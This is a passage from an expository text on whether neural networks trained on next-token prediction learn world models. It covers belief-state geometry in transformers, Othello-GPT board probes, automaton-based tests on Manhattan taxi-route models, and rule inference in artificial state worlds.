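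The first item is defective. The inspector multiplies each probability by the chance of a defect in that condition, which gives 0.05 for sound and 0.25 for worn, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.167 and 0.833. The machine may have changed since, so the probability that it is now sound is 0.167 × 0.9 + 0.833 × 0.1 = 0.233. The probability that the next item is defective is 0.233 × 0.1 + 0.767 × 0.5 = 0.407.

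| Items so far | Probability that the machine is now sound | Forecast of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Defective | 0.233 | 0.407 |
| Defective, then good | 0.383 | 0.347 |
| Good | 0.614 | 0.254 |
| Good, then defective | 0.293 | 0.383 |

The order of the items matters here, because recent items say more about the machine's present condition. In general, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. If b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief after seeing x is

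b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

The denominator is the probability of x under the old belief. The inspector can discard the record of past items and keep only b, because b contains everything in the record that helps predict future items.

### Pasts that differ only later

The forecast of a defect is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the probability that the machine is sound, so anyone who knows the inspector's forecast can calculate the inspector's belief. In other processes, different beliefs can lead to the same forecast. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 can infer that the random digit comes next. After 1, 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or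 the fixed 1 of the cycle. In both cases the right forecast is 50% for each value.

If the next digit is 0, the two pasts become 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction from physics, groups two pasts together if every possible future has the same probability after either of them. To reach the minimum loss, a predictor that keeps only a fixed-size memory and updates it with each symbol, as a recurrent neural network does, must have different memories for pasts in different groups. The probability of a future is a product of one-step forecasts, so if two pasts are in different groups, their correct next-symbol forecasts differ after some continuation. A network with the same memory after both pasts would make the same forecast after that continuation, and would be wrong in at least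 one case. With the repeating cycle, it could do no better than 50%, which adds one bit to the loss at a step where a correct forecast would add none.

The argument is weaker for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer can use all the earlier symbols for each forecast. It can therefore represent 0, 1 and 1, 0 identically when it forecasts the third digit, then use the original digits to forecast the fourth. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem by Hu and colleagues that minimising next-symbol loss does not guarantee a belief state in a transformer's final layer. In any architecture, merging two pasts does not raise the loss if the data always end before the difference matters, and raises it very little if the difference seldom matters.

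### A fractal inside a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and their colleagues tested whether transformers represent belief states anyway. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step it stays in its state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits the letter for its new state with probability 85% and each other letter with probability 7.5%.

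A belief about which of three hidden states the source is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point towards one corner by an amount that depends on its current position, and repeating these moves produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. A perfect predictor needs infinitely many belief states, even though the source has only three hidden states.

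The network had four layers, each with one attention head, and read up to ten letters. It was trained only to minimise log loss on the next letter. The layers passed along a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream. The probe was a linear regression from these numbers to the three probabilities in the correct belief state. It recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

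A probe with enough coefficients can find almost any pattern, but this one has only 195, and there are 59,049 sequences of ten letters. When Shai and colleagues fitted it to 20% of the inputs, it did about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and networks with lower loss represented it more accurately.

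But Mess3 cannot show whether the network represents more than its next forecast, because each belief in this process corresponds to a different forecast and a linear formula converts one into the other. A second process, used to test this, repeatedly emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit.

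The probe could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, but it could from all the layers together. Distances between beliefs in the network closely matched the correct distances (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), while differences between next-digit forecasts explained the network's distances poorly (R² of 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its current forecast. These distinctions were missing from the final layer, which fits the theory because that layer needs only enough information to forecast the next digit.

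The network could have reached low loss without arranging its beliefs so that a linear probe could read them. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the same source perfectly but does not represent belief states linearly. The linear arrangement seems to be an inductive bias of networks trained by gradient descent. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the trained network uses the beliefs that the probe finds.

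### How the network computes its beliefs

Belief updating goes one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this mismatch. Its attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier positions, starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds a separate correction for each symbol. Each step further back multiplies a symbol's correction by a constant factor, which is 0.55 when the source moves to each other state with probability 15%.

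This sum ignores how the letters interact as evidence, and it produces a fractal different from the correct one. The next part of the layer then reshapes that fractal to closely match the true beliefs on the training sequences, although the network never carries out the Bayesian update step by step.

A network may also start with a simpler picture of the world than the data support. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, the units the network reads. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as combinations. A joint belief about all five processes takes 242 numbers, but when the processes are independent, five separate beliefs of two numbers each contain the same information. The trained transformers used about ten dimensions, with separate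 dimensions for each process.

When the processes depended on each other in ways that separate beliefs about each process cannot capture, the networks still learned separate beliefs first. They added dimensions later in training, which reduced the loss further. A network whose training stops early may therefore treat connected parts of the world as independent, with only slightly higher loss. In these experiments, each belief about a process gives a different forecast of its next output, so they do not test whether networks distinguish pasts that give the same next forecast but different later ones.

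### Belief states in large language models

The transformers in these experiments were small, and each was trained on the same source it was later tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing open language models prompts of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so these 30 were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models' forecasts improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

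Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the last 5,000 positions, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and process. In the main model, the probe had 4,096 inputs but only 1,000 training positions, so it could fit its training data perfectly even if the model did not represent the beliefs. The R² figures come from the other 4,000 positions, where probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs scored close to zero.

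Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information by changing the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Putting an unrelated belief there made the forecasts much worse. Two kinds of change designed to preserve the belief left the forecasts about as good as before.

The models' forecasts were less impressive than the probe results suggest. The main model's typical forecast was about as accurate as one based on only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that small readouts trained on the intermediate layers usually forecast better than the model, so the activations seem to contain information that the output does not fully use. On two of the four families of processes, the smallest model often did no better than a forecaster that remembers a single letter. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict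 well.

### What the observations never reveal

Even a perfect belief state describes only the features of the source that affect the observations. If the machine in the factory can be red or green, and its colour has no effect on defects, the inspector's forecasts are the same for both colours, so representing the colour would not lower a network's loss.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same observations. One device might generate the cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit by tossing a coin when the random digit is due. Another might toss the coin at the start of each cycle and store the result. Both devices produce any given sequence with the same probability, so prediction loss cannot distinguish them. An intervention can, as with the two models of sleep and mood. If someone sets the stored digit in the second device to 1, the next random digit will be 1, while the first device has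 no stored digit to change.

*Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) gives a method for deciding whether two models produce the same process. The method converts both models into a standard form and compares the results. It covers quantum as well as classical models, because quantum mathematics can sometimes describe an ordinary sequence of symbols more compactly.

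Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on such a sequence in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. The sequence has four symbols. A hidden Markov process would need infinitely many states to generate it, but a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, is enough. Two numbers describe an observer's belief about the qubit, as the position of a point in a disc. When the point is at the centre, seeing a symbol moves it about 27% of the way towards one of four places on the rim.

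Ordinary transformers and recurrent networks learned the disc. The angles between beliefs in the networks matched the angles in the theory with an R² of at least 0.99. For beliefs from a classical approximation that remembers the last three symbols, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56. This approximation is a fairly weak baseline, because many of its belief states are either identical or at right angles, so it cannot match a continuous disc. The networks also learned the compact beliefs for a third process, which no finite quantum system can generate.

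These networks represent the disc, although nothing in them is physically quantum, because it is the smallest description of how the probabilities of future symbols depend on past ones. That description depends only on the probabilities of the sequences. Riechers and colleagues conclude that the networks learn a kind of world model that need not follow the physics of whatever produced the data. If a classical computer with an enormous number of internal states generated the same sequence, a network trained on it would presumably still learn the disc. Its representation would describe the process accurately but look nothing like the computer. Recovering the computer's own states would require restricting which mechanisms are possible or observing the inside of the computer.

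### Tests that a low loss rules out

The theory of belief states describes predictors that reach the minimum loss, which no language model does. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a guarantee for recurrent networks whose loss may remain well above that minimum. The guarantee concerns the text a network generates by repeatedly sampling a next token and appending it.

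A test here is a yes-or-no function that reads a real text up to some point, followed by k tokens from either the real text or the network. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs "yes" on the network's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions. For the repeating cycle, a test with k = 2 could check whether the second digit after an opening 0, 1 is a 0. Real continuations always pass, but those from a network that treated 0, 1 and 1, 0 as the same would pass only half the time.

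The theorem sets a tolerance ε and limits on the size and running time of the tests, which must also be recurrent networks. The training procedure finds the network with the lowest next-token loss at a given size, then does the same at a slightly larger size. If the larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k nats per token, the procedure keeps the smaller one. Otherwise it tries larger sizes. If the starting size is chosen at random, two networks are enough with probability at least 0.9, and no test within the limits has an advantage above ε against the network that the procedure keeps.

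The proof turns any successful test into a better predictor. If a test has advantage α, we can multiply the probability of the continuations it flags by e^(−α) and rescale. This lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token, and a slightly larger recurrent network can compute it. So if no slightly larger network lowers the loss by ε²/(4k), no test has an advantage above ε, and we can conclude this without knowing what the tests are. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the improvement to rule out is 0.00025 nats per token.

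Two sizes are usually enough because the total fall in loss is limited. A network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln V, where V is the number of different tokens, and no loss is below zero. At most 4k ln V/ε² increases in size can therefore each lower the loss by ε²/(4k) or more. The procedure picks its starting size from ten times as many options, so the chance that the next increase lowers the loss by that much is at most one in ten.

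The network's size grows at most in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where k is the number of tokens the tests read, ℓ is the largest test size and ε is the tolerance. This bound is cubic in k and linear in ℓ, and it does not depend on the length of the documents. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 16.

Running time is a much bigger problem, because the bound on it grows exponentially with k. In the construction, the network goes through every possible continuation of k tokens before it chooses the next token. Cao and Vempala think some increase in running time of this kind is unavoidable. Their example is a text that gives a large number followed by its prime factors. A small test can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is, as far as anyone knows, intractable. A real language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so the theorem does not show that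 it would pass such a test.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest population loss for each size. It does not establish how much data this takes or whether gradient descent can do it. It guarantees a stronger kind of forecast accuracy, over k tokens instead of one, for texts that begin as real ones do. Because the tests use only text, they cannot distinguish the device that stores its random digit from the one that does not.

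### Adding a loss on the next hidden state

Another approach is to change the training objective so that a transformer has to keep a belief state. Next-latent prediction, the method of Teoh and colleagues, adds a small second network during training. This network takes the transformer's hidden state (its final-layer activations) at one position, along with the actual next token, and predicts the hidden state at the next position. Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus the error of this prediction and a penalty for differences between the token forecasts made from the predicted and real hidden states.

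They prove that if the next-token forecasts are exactly right and the second network predicts the next hidden state exactly, then the hidden state h is a belief state. In the proof, h gives the probabilities of the next token, and h and that token together give the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. So h must contain everything in the past that matters for the future. For the repeating cycle, a transformer that gave 0, 1 and 1, 0 the same hidden state could no longer satisfy both conditions. If the next token were 0, the second network would predict the same next hidden state in both cases, but the correct forecasts after that 0 are opposite.

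Teoh and colleagues define a belief state as any summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future, so a hidden state h that stored every past token would qualify. The theorem guarantees that h keeps the information needed for prediction, but not that it discards the rest. The limited size of h and the simplicity of the second network encourage compression but don't guarantee it.

In one experiment, small transformers had to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. Those trained with ordinary next-token prediction solved 33.1% of the problems, and those trained with next-latent prediction solved 54.8%. Predicting eight hidden states ahead instead of one raised this to 58.7%. A transformer trained to predict eight extra tokens solved 57.3%, so much of the improvement may come from predicting further ahead, whether the model predicts tokens or hidden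 states.

A second task shows how next-token training can stall at a low loss. The network is given a graph with several arms extending from a centre and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first step requires finding the right arm. During training, the network is given the correct previous step, which determines the next one, so it can learn the later steps and still guess the first. With five arms, guessing adds about 2.3 bits to the loss on a single token of the path, and the network may never learn to do better. Networks trained with next-latent prediction solved nearly all the graphs at each of the three sizes Teoh and colleagues tried.

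They also trained a two-layer transformer to track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of 12 tokens. The transformer failed on sequences of 36 tokens, but the small second network had learned an update rule that was still more than 95% accurate when the network ran on its own from the first hidden state.

The effect on ordinary language modelling was much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The best next-latent model averaged 59.21% on standard benchmarks, against 58.82% for ordinary training, and the gains were not consistent across tasks. Its next-token loss on the same kind of text was about 0.03 nats per token higher than with ordinary training. The hidden states encouraged by next-latent prediction clearly help with planning and tracking on the smaller tasks, but the evidence for a benefit at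 this scale is weak, and Teoh and colleagues did not examine the structure of the hidden states.

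## Othello boards, street maps and small artificial worlds

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position exactly, and in a city, the starting corner and the turns determine the current corner. The correct belief state therefore puts all its probability on one position, whereas someone watching a hidden Markov process usually remains unsure of its current state. Anyone who knows the rules or the street map can calculate that position, compare it with what a trained network represents, and test the network on moves absent from its training data.

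### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The discs in between then change to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs along these lines, and a single move can change the colours of many discs.

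In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 games between tournament players. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after training on tournament games, and 93.29% with no training.

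The network could not have reached these scores by memorising games. When Li and colleagues removed every random game that opened with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square off the network's activations as black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer, against about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself, so perhaps the probe worked out the board from the moves. The poor result on the untrained network counts against this but does not rule it out.

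Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black and white. Converting between the two sets of labels requires swapping the colours on every second move, which a single linear formula cannot do. The model had represented the board linearly, but the earlier linear probes missed this because they were trained to detect absolute colours.

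A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the represented board, and found that this changed the network's predictions. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors, when the network was still predicting moves for the original board, to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding a probe's direction to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

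### Many local rules

The network does not always compute the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler clues may be enough by then, because nearly every empty square is likely to be legal. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network probably uses both the board and the simpler clues.

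In 2024 Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one of the neurons that Lin and colleagues found. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 already hold discs, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule is often right, but A4 may have been legal because it flipped discs along a different line, in which case the discs on these squares keep their colours.

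Singh and colleagues tested how much such rules explain. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons whose trees used one pattern of three squares that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern was present, and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the matching pattern and 0.8% with a different one. The network still chose legal moves about 99.8% of the time, so it must have other ways of finding them.

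This is consistent with the earlier finding that the network represents the board. The network can represent the board and use that representation, but still update it by rules that occasionally fail. Prediction loss penalises such a rule only as often as it fails in real games.

Some failures are visible if we look beyond the most probable move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58, so a program that sampled its moves from these probabilities would play an illegal move at that point in about one game in 14. Giving 7.1% to illegal moves raises the expected log loss on that move at least 0.1 bits above the minimum, even if the most probable move is always legal.

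In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with larger models, retraining seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same games. After two million games, the models' most probable move was illegal 8% to 17% of the time. After the full set of random games, it was illegal less than 0.1% of the time for every model. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 3% and 6% even with the full set.

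Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely match one model's activations to another's, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the probe results. The match is good evidence that the models learned similar things, but models that had all learned the same collection of local rules would presumably match too.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The best forecast averages the two games' legal moves, weighting each game by its probability given the moves so far, so the network has to infer the rules as well as the position. On a scale where a uniform guess scores 0 and the lowest possible loss scores 1, the network scored 0.991 on ordinary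 games and 0.983 on the variant. Directions in the network's activations that edited its represented board in one game worked nearly as well in the other, which suggests that the network represents both boards in the same format.

### A lift with a thousand floors

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that checking whether a model's moves are legal is a poor test of its world model, and they derive better tests from a theorem about automata. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states, and in each state every symbol either leads to one particular next state or is not allowed. Othello and street maps both fit this description.

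A lift in a four-storey building is a much smaller example. The states are the floors, and the symbols U and D move the lift up or down one floor. The lift starts on floor 1. D is not allowed on floor 1, and U is not allowed on floor 4.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem groups two histories together if they allow exactly the same continuations. If there are finitely many groups, the smallest automaton that produces these sequences has one state for each group. In the lift, the histories U and UUD both end on floor 2, so they belong together. The histories U and UU end on floors 2 and 3, which both allow U and D as the next move. No single move distinguishes them, but the continuation UU is possible from floor 2 and impossible from floor 3. The theorem guarantees that any two states of the smallest automaton differ in at least one continuation, although it may be long.

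A forecaster can therefore score well on next moves without distinguishing most of the states. Suppose the building has 1,000 floors and the lift moves at random wherever it can. A forecaster that ignores the history and always gives U and D a 50% probability each is wrong only on the top and bottom floors, where the lift spends about a thousandth of its time. If it sampled moves from its forecasts, about one in 2,000 would be illegal. Its average log loss is only about 0.001 bits per move above the minimum, yet the forecaster contains no information about which floor the lift is on.

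Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a forecaster that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They also prove that a model whose forecasts allow exactly the legal symbols after every valid history has recovered the whole automaton, but a model can be nearly right about the next symbol and still be far from recovering the automaton.

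Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%. In the lift, a model that allowed DU after U but not after UUD would fail. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that truly distinguish those states which the model also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

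### New York taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. They took the start and end of real rides and generated turn-by-turn directions between them, such as north, north, east. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and the directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

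All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their most probable next turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. They produced a valid route between a new start and destination 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The new tests separated the networks, and they also separated the two versions of Othello-GPT.

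| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Tournament Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% |

In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues let a network write out a route but replaced some of its turns, chosen at random, with other random legal turns. A valid way to the destination always remained. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, both networks trained on shortest routes completed fewer than 10% of their routes. The network trained on random walks completed 74% even when they replaced 75% of its turns.

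They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding a false one only when a route could not continue without it. The map from the random-walk network, the best of the three, contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. When Vafa and colleagues randomly corrupted correct routes as often as the network made errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone do not explain the network's false streets.

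These maps used starts and destinations chosen at random from the whole city instead of from real rides. That change alone reduced the share of valid routes from above 95% to between 65% and 80%.

Low distinction recall does not necessarily mean that a network forecasts badly. A perfect forecaster of shortest routes gives no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would have low distinction recall, yet it might be an excellent model of how these taxis drive. The same goes for tournament Othello, in which strong players avoid many legal moves. But the invalid routes after detours are real errors. They can occur despite low loss because a detour creates a history that shortest routes never contain. Random walks contain every kind of turn, so a detour is an ordinary input for the network trained on them.

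The random-walk network also learned from more data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest-route network. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the network trained with simulated traffic was the same size as the random-walk network and learned from 1.7 billion tokens, but did no better than the shortest-route network. The effects of the amount and kind of data are harder to separate for Othello, where there were well over a hundred times as many random games as tournament games.

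Even the random-walk network failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but began to fail some as they lengthened the continuations. The test is strict because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure, and some mismatches may involve turns whose probability is near the 1% threshold. Still, a network with a consistent map would have passed many more.

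### Whether legal moves were ever evidence of a map

A high score is stronger evidence that a network has a map if a network without one would score poorly. In the tall lift, a forecaster with no information about the floor scores 99.95%, so that score is not evidence of a map. In Manhattan, intersections have on average about two exits among eight compass directions, so a network that guessed a direction would usually be wrong. A score near 100% there is therefore good evidence that a network has learned which turns are possible on ordinary routes, and the probes suggest it does this by tracking its location.

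A high legal-turn score does not show that a network has an accurate street map. The three taxi networks had nearly the same score, but only one handled detours, so the score could not have been evidence of that ability. People want a map mainly for trips they have not made before, and a score on familiar trips is evidence about new ones only if the errors a network would make on new trips also show up on familiar ones.

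Averaging over turns also understates how many routes contain an error. The shortest routes are about 40 tokens long. If 99.9% of a network's turns are legal and its errors are independent, about 4% of routes that long will contain an illegal turn.

Othello-GPT's legal-move rate was reasonable evidence that it wasn't guessing at random and, together with the results when an opening was withheld from training, that it wasn't repeating memorised games. The rate was weak evidence that the model represented the board until Li and colleagues found such a representation in its activations and edited it. The version trained on random games later passed the compression and distinction tests almost perfectly, so the early interpretation was largely right for that model. The version trained on tournament games made legal moves about 95% of the time, but it almost never treated two openings the same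 way when they led to the same board.

### Predicting several turns at once

Networks fail these tests at longer continuations, so an obvious remedy is to train on longer ones. In multi-token prediction, a network predicts the next several tokens from the same point instead of only the next one. After training, engineers discard the extra outputs and the network generates text one token at a time.

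Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, argue that multi-token prediction pulls together the representations of histories that lead to the same future. The compression test requires this, but multi-token prediction can also pull together places that should stay separate. Suppose a city has only two routes, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. A network learning to predict two steps ahead must predict E from A. Both C and D lead to E, so the training signal for E strengthens the connection from A to D as well as the one from A to C. Zhong and colleagues found this effect in a small linear model, although the step from A to D never occurred in the data.

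In larger artificial street networks, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the average probability of a particular illegal shortcut from 0.0022% to 0.0133% and lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.8% to 98.9%. To limit this, Zhong and colleagues added two penalties. One pulls each long-range prediction towards the network's hidden state after it reads the actual steps in between, an idea similar to the next-latent prediction of Teoh and colleagues. The other pulls the prediction towards the network's stored representation of the correct token. With both penalties, the shortcut's probability was 0.0082%.

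They also trained networks on the shortest taxi routes.

| Training | Similarity of hidden states at the same place | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Valid with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.820 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens with penalties | 0.851 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 73.3% |

Compared with ordinary training, the hidden states for different routes to the same place became much more alike, but behaviour improved only slightly. The full method's gains in compression and detours were about twice their standard error, with 1,000 trials for each figure, and distinction precision fell. Making the hidden states for different histories more alike does not teach a network which streets exist, and predicting eight turns of a shortest route provides no examples of what to do after a detour.

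### Transitions that follow from a rule

The taxi routes left out detours but still contained most streets. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) asked what happens when the data omit a fact completely but contain enough information to infer it. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with a few actions that lead from one state to another. In one world the actions are left and right, and right always undoes left. The transitions are otherwise random, so the states have no other order to discover.

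They trained networks on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the remaining 5%, all of which followed from the rule and the transitions in the training data. For example, if left leads from state 1 to state 2, then right must lead from 2 to 1. Other worlds had different rules:

- Commutativity: two actions lead to the same place in either order.
- Composition: one action has the same effect as two others in sequence, as "grandparent" means "parent of a parent".
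- Periodicity: repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

In ordinary next-state training, a network reads a state and an action, predicts the next state, then repeats this from that next state with another action. Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer kind of recurrent network) all learned the training transitions, but they did no better than chance on the held-out transitions under any of the rules above. In the left–right world, a transformer scored 100% on the training transitions and about 0.4% on the held-out ones. Making the transformer 17 times larger, enlarging the world or training for longer did not help.

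This can happen because the loss excludes the held-out transitions. A network that reads the current state can predict the next one using only a table with an entry for each state and action. The left–right world has 2,048 entries, and about 102 of them never occur in training. A network can put any of 1,024 states in each of these entries without changing its loss, so about 2¹⁰²⁰ complete tables have the same loss, and only one of them follows the rule. New paths from the same source would omit the same entries, so even the minimum population loss doesn't determine the table.

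The data nevertheless contain overwhelming evidence for the rule. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the rule a prior weight of one in a million and otherwise expects each new transition to lead to any state with equal probability. Once it has seen that left leads from 1 to 2, the rule predicts with certainty that right leads from 2 to 1, while the alternative gives this a probability of 1/1,024. Each pair multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1,024, so three pairs make it about a thousand times as probable as the alternative. The training data contain over 900 pairs. The rule would lower a Bayesian learner's summed loss on nearly every pair, because each transition is scored before the learner has seen it. A network trains on the same transitions repeatedly, and its training loss ends up near zero with or without the rule.

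The networks' errors were also systematic, reflecting an inductive bias that is wrong for these worlds. When Detkov and Thomson asked a network where left leads from a state and it had never learned the answer, it often gave the state that right leads to. Such copying accounted for 64% of the errors across architectures and the non-trivial worlds, even though the training data contradicted it at almost every other state.

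### Hiding the states in between

A small change to the training objective gave very different results. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, the network reads only the first state and the list of actions, and must predict every later state. The paths are the same as before, but the network has to work out the middle state instead of reading it. With two actions per path, average accuracy on the held-out transitions rose to 96% for the left–right, commutativity and composition rules.

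This loss does not include the held-out transitions either, so a network could still fit every path perfectly while filling the missing entries at random. The improvement must therefore come from how networks learn under the new objective. A network that has to carry out two actions internally plausibly benefits from a representation in which the same operation works from any state and right reverses left. This representation takes time to develop. In the left–right world, the transformer had learned all the training transitions after 1,200 steps but did not reach 50% on the held-out ones until about 16,000. Stopping training when the loss was already low would have missed most of the improvement.

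The amount of evidence also matters. In the composition world, the network inferred 93% of the missing transitions when given 922 examples of the rule, but only 11% when given 128. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses included the rule would have needed far fewer examples.

The models failed on periodicity under both kinds of training. Accuracy stayed at chance even when Detkov and Thomson tried paths of up to eight actions, long enough to go all the way round every loop. The reason is unclear.

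Accuracy also fell when a transition needed more than one step of inference. Suppose that forward and right commute. From state 1, forward leads to 0 and right leads to 3, and from 0, right leads to 2. Forward must then lead from 3 to 2, because both routes from 1 end in the same place. The network can infer this in one step if the data include the other three transitions, but if one of those is missing, it has to infer that one first.

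A transformer trained on paths of two actions was right on 95% of the missing transitions that took one step to infer, 49% of those that took two, 15% for three and 5% for four, and was at chance beyond that. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy at two steps to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest transitions levelled off at roughly 20%. The network learned the transitions in order of depth, and each further step took about twice as long to learn as the one before, at least for the first four. It seems to build new inferences on earlier ones, because only 3% of its correct answers depended on another missing transition that it still had wrong, compared with 11% when Detkov and Thomson shuffled the transitions within each depth.

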